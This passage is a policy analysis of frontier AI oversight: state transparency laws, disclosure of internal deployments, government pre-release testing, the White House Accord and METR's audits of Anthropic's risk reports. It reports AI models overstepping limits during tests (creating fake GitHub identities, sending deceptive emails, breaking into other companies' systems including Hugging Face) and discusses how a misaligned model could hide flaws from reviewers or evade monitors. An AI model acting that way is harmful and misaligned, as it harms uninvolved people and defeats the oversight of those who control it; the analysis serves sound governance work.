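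CIRCIA is nevertheless a better model in one respect, because under its statute a substantial loss of confidentiality can be a reportable incident. The theft of secret data can therefore qualify before it injures anyone. New York may be able to combine the two approaches. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's new office make rules from the start and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident.

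A developer may redact whatever it needs to from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each ground is reasonable. For example, nobody should publish the details of a test in which a model helped to design a dangerous virus. But an outside biologist would need those details to judge whether the test was any good, and without them a reader may be left with little more than the company's conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

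SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. The developer does not have to send that version to the state. Illinois goes further by giving the developer's outside auditor access to the unredacted documents.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. The state reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or comes to believe one has occurred, so it may never have anything to report. A start-up that downloads the model and fine-tunes it with little computing power probably has no duty to report either, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself used.

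Some of the rules offer partial remedies. In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. The EU Code requires developers to follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The federal draft gives publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. This seems the most promising of the three ideas for open models, because the developer still has full control before the weights are published.

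**Models used only inside the company.** State law requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year without publishing anything about it, even though internal models may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models. The state instead receives the quarterly summary, but SB 53 sets almost no requirements for its contents.

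### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They first change the definition of internal deployment, which earlier writers had limited to models that nobody outside the company could use. Their definition includes any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. The older definition would miss a model that is sold to the public but also writes the code that trains its successor.

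Their full list has questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's internal rules. For companies that find the list too long, they pick out four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
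- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

The last item is a number that outsiders could track over time. If a company made 10,000 changes to its training process in a quarter and experts reviewed 60% of them, 4,000 would have had no expert review. A misaligned or compromised model could hide a flaw among those 4,000, which might then pass to the next generation of models. If the share reviewed fell to 30% the next quarter, that would be a warning even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

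Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. Without the second condition, a company that started using a far more capable model the day after filing could wait almost three months to report it. Charnock and colleagues admit that "significant change" needs a firmer definition. One possible definition is any change that invalidates the company's published safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But such changes may be frequent, and companies might rush the reports or describe the changes badly.

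Developers have good reasons to be cautious about what they publish. Figures on how much computing power a company devotes to internal research could reveal its strategy and push rivals to speed up. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. The proposed solution is to publish a high-level summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller, confidential version. This protects commercial secrets reasonably well, but it does less for a company embarrassed by what it would have to disclose, because the regulator is one of the readers it is worried about.

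A harder problem is that outsiders cannot easily check the reports. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. That seems too hopeful. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and a company can avoid finding problems by not looking for them. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

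Direct access produces better evidence than company summaries. The paper describes how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A quarterly company summary would not have included them, because Anthropic did not know about them.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little public evidence on how fully developers obey these laws. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. That finding was a reason for the law, so it doesn't show whether reporting has improved since.

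Published assessments mostly examine the text of the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. A low score of this kind shows that the law is narrow, which its sponsors would probably accept, but it doesn't show whether companies comply.

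The number of incident reports is not yet public either. California's first annual report on them is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets New York's first report for January 2028, and the engrossed Illinois text sets that state's for January 2029. California will publish only anonymized totals, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

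A total of zero reported incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that no frontier model had caused serious harm, that a company had decided an event fell just outside the definition, or that several thefts of model weights had occurred without injuring anyone. Safety engineers call events like these thefts near misses, and few governments collect reports of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, used public information to assess 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

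## Government testing before a model is released

In a pre-release evaluation, a government or an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. This gives officials their own evidence while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. With published plans and incident reports, officials depend on what the company tells them.

### What a developer hands over

CAISI is the main point of contact for such tests in the United States. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, and that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as all the major American frontier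 labs, which leaves out Meta.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

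Government testing can start before the final weeks leading up to release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments' testers access at various stages of development. Early testing leaves more time to fix faults, but the finished model needs to be tested again because its abilities and safeguards may be different.

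The developer decides what to do with the findings. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no duty to fix a fault or delay a release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The public knows little about the results. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after CAISI and its British counterpart tested their systems. This is good evidence that government testers can find faults a developer has missed, though it comes from the parties involved in the testing.

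CAISI has also published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the comparison used nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and an internal test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. Such scores show roughly how capable a model is, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon if its safeguards were removed.

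CAISI may have stopped publishing even this much. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate process led by national security agencies. It gave them 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because it measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses could fall outside the process.

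A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the partners get access, so the public may wait longer. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

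The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if its review overran.

Companies face no penalty for staying out of the testing framework, but doing so may still hurt them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, warn that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. McDermott, another law firm, sees a risk in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) that the framework will become a standard of care.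 A court might then treat a company that skipped the test as careless.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the detailed framework before officials finished it in time for the August deadline. On August 4, officials went through it with those companies and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those present. The White House showed companies the final text but did not let them copy or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

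The White House has not published the framework, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies take part.

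The review would also limit use of the model by "employees". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which state laws barely regulate, but the reported wording is too vague to be sure.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is more important for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach Chinese developers, as a lobbyist pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but it could have included American developers of open models.

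It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass published questions and attackers might learn from them. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for disputing a decision, and companies outside the meeting also need to know both.

Government testing affected releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told staff that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model". The general release came on July 9, two weeks after the request became public. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

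In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to a Politico report cited in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If such a delay lasts until a model's release, the model loses one of its few outside checks.

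### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The two companies' June 2026 proposals would both replace this voluntary system with legal duties. They differ on when the test happens and what a government can do about a bad result.

OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could release the model regardless of the findings. If CAISI missed a deadline set in statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

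Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that under OpenAI's design CAISI would be more like a red team with a duty of disclosure than a gate. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Disclosure could still be powerful. A company that released a model after CAISI had publicly found that it helped novices make a biological weapon would have to justify the release to its customers, and later perhaps to a court. But Khan points out that neither disclosure nor liability can undo a catastrophe, and this is the weakest point in OpenAI's design.

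Anthropic would have each large developer regularly engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would get the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish a review. Anthropic then sets out possible ways for an agency to block or deter dangerous models. The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
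- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several safeguards against abuse of these powers. The agency might have to win a lawsuit before any remedy took effect, though temporary measures would be available if a catastrophe was imminent. It might also have to act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk, and treat equally capable models alike.

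Anthropic's proposal does not clearly require an independent review before each release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which is due at least every six months, so a new model could be released after only the developer's own tests. The government might therefore act too late. OpenAI's plan would let the government examine each model earlier but would give it no power to act. A legislature could combine OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's remedies.

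The limit on the agency's discretion also has a drawback. Suppose the agency learned from classified intelligence of a danger that a private evaluator had missed. It could not act on that intelligence directly and would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job eventually, which would solve this problem. But then the government's own findings could trigger its powers, and much of the protection this limit provides would disappear.

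### What happens when the testers fall behind

Compulsory testing needs enough staff to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each submit six models a year, that each test takes one team four weeks, and that the government has two teams.

The developers submit 5 × 6 = 30 models a year, and testing them takes 30 × 4 = 120 team-weeks. Two teams working every week supply 2 × 52 = 104 team-weeks, enough for 26 tests, so the backlog grows by four tests a year. If the models arrive at even intervals, about twelve days apart, the last model of the first year waits seven and a half weeks for its test to start. By the end of the second year, the wait is more than fifteen weeks.

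Under OpenAI's rule, a developer can release a model if its test isn't finished by the deadline. The blueprint leaves the deadline to Congress, so this example assumes 30 days. The third model arrives when both teams are busy and waits almost four days. Its test would end on day 32, but the developer can release it on day 30. If the teams skip each model they cannot finish on time, every third submission goes untested, which is ten of the thirty models. A longer deadline would bring that number down towards four, because the teams would spend less time idle between tests.

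The rule also gives developers a reason to prefer that CAISI be overworked, and Congress could weaken the system by cutting the agency's budget. Khan objects that the duty would weaken as CAISI became more overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

If late testing leads to an extension, four extra weeks would be enough until about the middle of the first year. After that, the queue would outgrow the extension, and officials would again have to choose between releasing untested models and holding them. An extension works much better for a temporary rush. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them. If they had submitted all three on the same day, two teams could have started on two of them immediately, and the third would have needed only the four extra weeks.

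If a late test result counts as a refusal, no untested model is released, but the government's shortage of staff delays developers. The last model of the first year would get its result eleven and a half weeks after submission. Companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby for a better place in the queue, and an official who controlled the queue could punish a company by delaying its tests without refusing it anything.

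Small changes to the assumptions remove the backlog:

| Arrangement | Team-weeks needed | Team-weeks available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 120 | 104 | 16 short |
| Five submissions per developer | 100 | 104 | 4 spare |
| One-week checks for half the submissions, as minor updates | 75 | 104 | 29 spare |
| Three test teams | 120 | 156 | 36 spare |

Shorter checks for minor updates look like the best place to start, and OpenAI's plan already calls for thresholds for when a new version needs another test. A third team would be cheap next to what developers spend. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, but expects the main difficulty to be hiring scarce experts whom the industry can pay more. If there were enough staff for ordinary demand, an extension would be the most sensible response to a late test, since it would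 rarely need to be long.

Anthropic's reviews would put less strain on the testers. Five developers with two risk reports each a year would need ten reviews annually, so the same two teams could spend over ten weeks on each review. But some models would reach the public between reviews.

### Objections to testing

The most obvious drawback is delay. A rival may release a better model during a month-long review, and a developer that submits a nearly finished model has little development work left to do while it waits. A rule that applied to every American developer would at least delay them all, but it would not delay Chinese developers. Under the June order, the delay lets operators of critical infrastructure use a model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers get it. That benefit seems worth the two weeks or so that GPT-5.6 waited.

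Security is a more serious worry. A model without safeguards is probably the most dangerous version to have stolen, and each outside tester with access to it gives thieves another place to steal it from. Anthropic would require anyone with this access to protect the model in proportion to the harm its theft could do.

Tests can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, Nolan reports. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. In another case, a mistake by Irregular, a private tester, gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a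 test, and the model broke into another company's systems. These cases are a good reason to require testers to contain and monitor the models they test, but they don't justify leaving testing to developers, whose own tests have gone wrong in the same way.

Favouritism is harder to prevent. CNBC reported that partners now need government approval to get early access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

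The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) traces part of the problem to the order itself, under which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the federation proposes that NIST publish some. Published criteria would not stop an official from favouring one company, but the others could cite them in a complaint. Anthropic's requirement of equal treatment, with a quick appeal to a court, would go further.

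The last objection is that the tests are not ready. According to Khan, there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or automated AI research, and even tests of cyber and biological capabilities lack a common standard. A pass on a bad test could be worse than no test if it persuaded a developer to relax its safeguards. In response, OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and making evaluation compulsory later. A requirement could start much sooner for cyberattack, where testers can at least watch a model try to break into a practice network. For loss of control, publishing the results as research would be safer for now than certifying any model as safe.

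### Government or private testers

Khan argues that Congress should consider having the government do the testing itself. Licensed private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with cloud computing services sold to federal agencies, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner than a new private industry, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and would be close to classified information about weapons.

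The queue calculation mostly supports this. Two teams cannot keep up with thirty tests a year, but a government that can hire three teams does not need a new industry. Khan accepts that a mixture may be sensible if the number of models grows.

However, a government evaluator can be independent of the developer and still be subject to political pressure. CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Earlier in 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A company in such a dispute might reasonably prefer a private evaluator.

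As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could assess the models while officials kept the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They would still depend on the government for funds, but officials would find it harder to ignore a published assessment from such a center.

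### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

*Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to aircraft. Amodei has in mind the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new designs and can ground an aircraft later. The comparison is useful because it shows that a country can require independent checks of a complicated product and still have a large industry making it.

Certification can also fail. FAA-authorized Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators then grounded the fleet. The case shows the risk of leaving checks to a company's own staff, and why a regulator also needs the power to act after approval.

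Frontier models are harder to test than aircraft. Engineers have a century of accidents to learn from and broadly agree about what makes an aircraft unsafe, whereas tests for loss of control over an AI model hardly exist. Certifying an aircraft also takes years, while the developers in the calculation submit a new model every two months. Amodei worries in the same essay that new drugs designed with AI will overload regulators set up for a slower pace, and a regulator of AI models could face the same problem.

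Anthropic's actual clauses are closer to the American rules for cars, which Amodei also uses as a comparison. Carmakers certify that their own new cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if they do not. Recalls work because owners can bring their cars back. A recall would also work for a closed AI model, but not for weights that other people already have.

Unlike an aircraft that has not yet flown, an unreleased AI model can endanger people in another city. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model. A government test in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

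## Voluntary commitments, internal controls and outside audits

Preventing an accident like the Hugging Face break-in depends mainly on what a developer does internally while building and testing a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers this work. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the Accord applies to today's frontier models as well as future systems.

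### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to set up four layers of controls and audits.

The innermost layer is the company's internal controls. Staff monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. They use test results and logs of the models' actions to issue alerts and set restrictions. If an agent tried to leave its test environment, for example, a control might block the connection and warn an engineer.

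An internal team then checks whether the controls work and whether somebody has fixed the problems they reveal. This team needs the alerts and logs, but it should also run its own trials, because a lack of alerts can mean that a control is broken rather than that there was nothing to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, mentions that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

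An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the same controls and reports to an independent committee of the board, which also hears from the internal team and the staff who run the controls. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Unlike the auditor and the internal staff, the committee has some authority over the chief executive. If the internal team finds a fault two days before a launch and managers overrule the team, the directors can reverse that decision. That authority is weaker at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

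The text leaves much to the companies. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it does not set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test or name the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The four clauses also don't define "independent" or set how often audits take place. They don't require anyone to publish the audit or send it to the government, so a finding that a model was dangerous could stay within the company. They also don't require a company to withhold a model after a bad result. The areas they list don't include automated AI research, one of the four risks that dominate the debate.

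### The deadlines agreed in December

On December 3 the White House and the signers set some deadlines, which CNA lists. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

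Under the timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards do. That is defensible, since an auditor can spend the first weeks learning how the company works, but the January board meetings will probably have little independent evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR needed four researchers and 11 weeks for one study at Anthropic. An auditor who started on December 31 and took as long would finish on March 18, more than six weeks after the committees are supposed to meet. A company that already works with an evaluator could get results sooner.

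### What could make the promises bind

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. As National Law Review explains, the Accord creates no federal requirement, imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts it with the June order on pre-release testing and sees the White House moving towards lighter regulation.

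Reputation is the only pressure that applies to the whole Accord, and it works best when outsiders can see a breach. A company will find it hard to hide that it has named no auditor by New Year's Day, but customers cannot see whether its monitoring catches anything.

Federal law also bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. These laws do not require a company to make promises, but a company can be penalized for misleading people about whether it keeps them. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order against further misrepresentations, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

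A similar case over the Accord would depend on how specific the company had been. It is hard to prove that controls are not "robust", the Accord's word, but someone can check a company's statement that it has hired an outside auditor. The December deadlines help because they prompt companies to make statements that can be checked. The federal government may not bring such a case, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the president's AI task force and the president prefers self-policing. State attorneys general could bring one on their own.

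Securities law forbids materially false statements to investors. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and Anthropic was preparing in November to go public, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. If one of these companies falsely told investors that its auditor had found no serious faults, shareholders who lost money could sue. However, courts tend to dismiss suits over vaguely optimistic statements, and the law doesn't protect people other than shareholders, such as patients of a hospital that a model attacked.

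A large developer can also give a promise legal force by adding it to its safety framework, which California law makes binding until the company changes it.

Government agencies could add another incentive by refusing to buy from developers that lack an outside audit, or by writing the audit into their contracts. None of the Accord's four layers includes such a requirement. No legislation has followed yet, although the signers accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". After hiring auditors voluntarily, the signers would find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impractical.

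### How companies kept their earlier promises

The commitments that companies began making to the Biden White House in 2023 provide some evidence of how well companies keep such pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence of each indicator in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

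The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with four points (13%).

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure matches the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, and the other two companies that scored can only have earned one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

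Half the companies also scored nothing on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they got for their testing agreements. The best average was 92%, for marking AI-made sound and images, but half the companies got those points automatically because they made no such models.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. It does not prove that the company broke the commitment, since the companies had never promised to publish evidence for seven of the eight. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more with little danger.

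The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some companies may have promised mostly things they would have done anyway.

Vague wording in a commitment causes problems later. The 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1. Google could reply that it had never promised to publish on the day of release, but until it published, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous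 abilities.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Forkast reported that an expert panel that graded developers in 2026 found that industry leaders had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute over one such change. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and cited costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models for several months.

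Flexibility is a good reason to replace a test that no longer measures anything useful, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, because such a promise matters only when keeping it goes against the developer's interests.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. The Accord does poorly on all three. Its commitments are the same for Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, as for OpenAI. Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done six months after signing. For the Accord that would be March 29, 2027, but the signers have not promised to do this.

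### What an outside auditor does

The auditor and the company first agree on the questions, the access and the terms of publication. The auditor then studies documents, interviews staff and, if the agreement allows, tests the systems. The company usually gets a draft before publication so that it can correct errors and ask the auditor to remove secrets.

A developer could pass a compliance audit even if its AI agents remained dangerous. Suppose it has promised that an automated monitor will watch those agents. A compliance audit might confirm that the monitor is running. An audit of controls would test how well the monitor works, perhaps by planting 200 forbidden actions in the logs and counting how many it catches. If it catches 180, a risk assessment would examine whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe with actions like the 20 it missed.

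The Accord calls for an audit of controls, while METR's work at Anthropic goes further and assesses risk. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically examining a whole company is much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. This makes sense if much of the danger comes from models used inside the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

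Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic maintains that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from such misalignment if it were present. It rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

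METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

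METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but it based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on the safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

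So METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted much of the argument for that conclusion. A headline reporting only the agreement would leave out those doubts, which matter because the main reason for the low estimate might no longer hold if the next model is far more capable. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.

Anthropic gave METR better terms for later work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing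 what was redacted.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic may later expand its rights. Reuters had reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

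METR's wider access, which included a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data, led to a more specific disagreement. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Readers could not follow all of the reasoning, however. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from a companion study of how quickly its research was speeding up, because the evidence might help competitors.

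### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani. AI companies do give it access and free model tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It therefore has something to lose if a company ends the relationship.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants would generally have to recuse themselves from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

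Some people who work for outside evaluators have personal ties to AI developers. Mother Jones mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. METR could keep Cotra off work on OpenAI, but the field is small, which limits the number of people who could replace her.

Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, despite friendly relations between the two organizations. But METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic does not give it any power over the company, and the next evaluator may be less willing.

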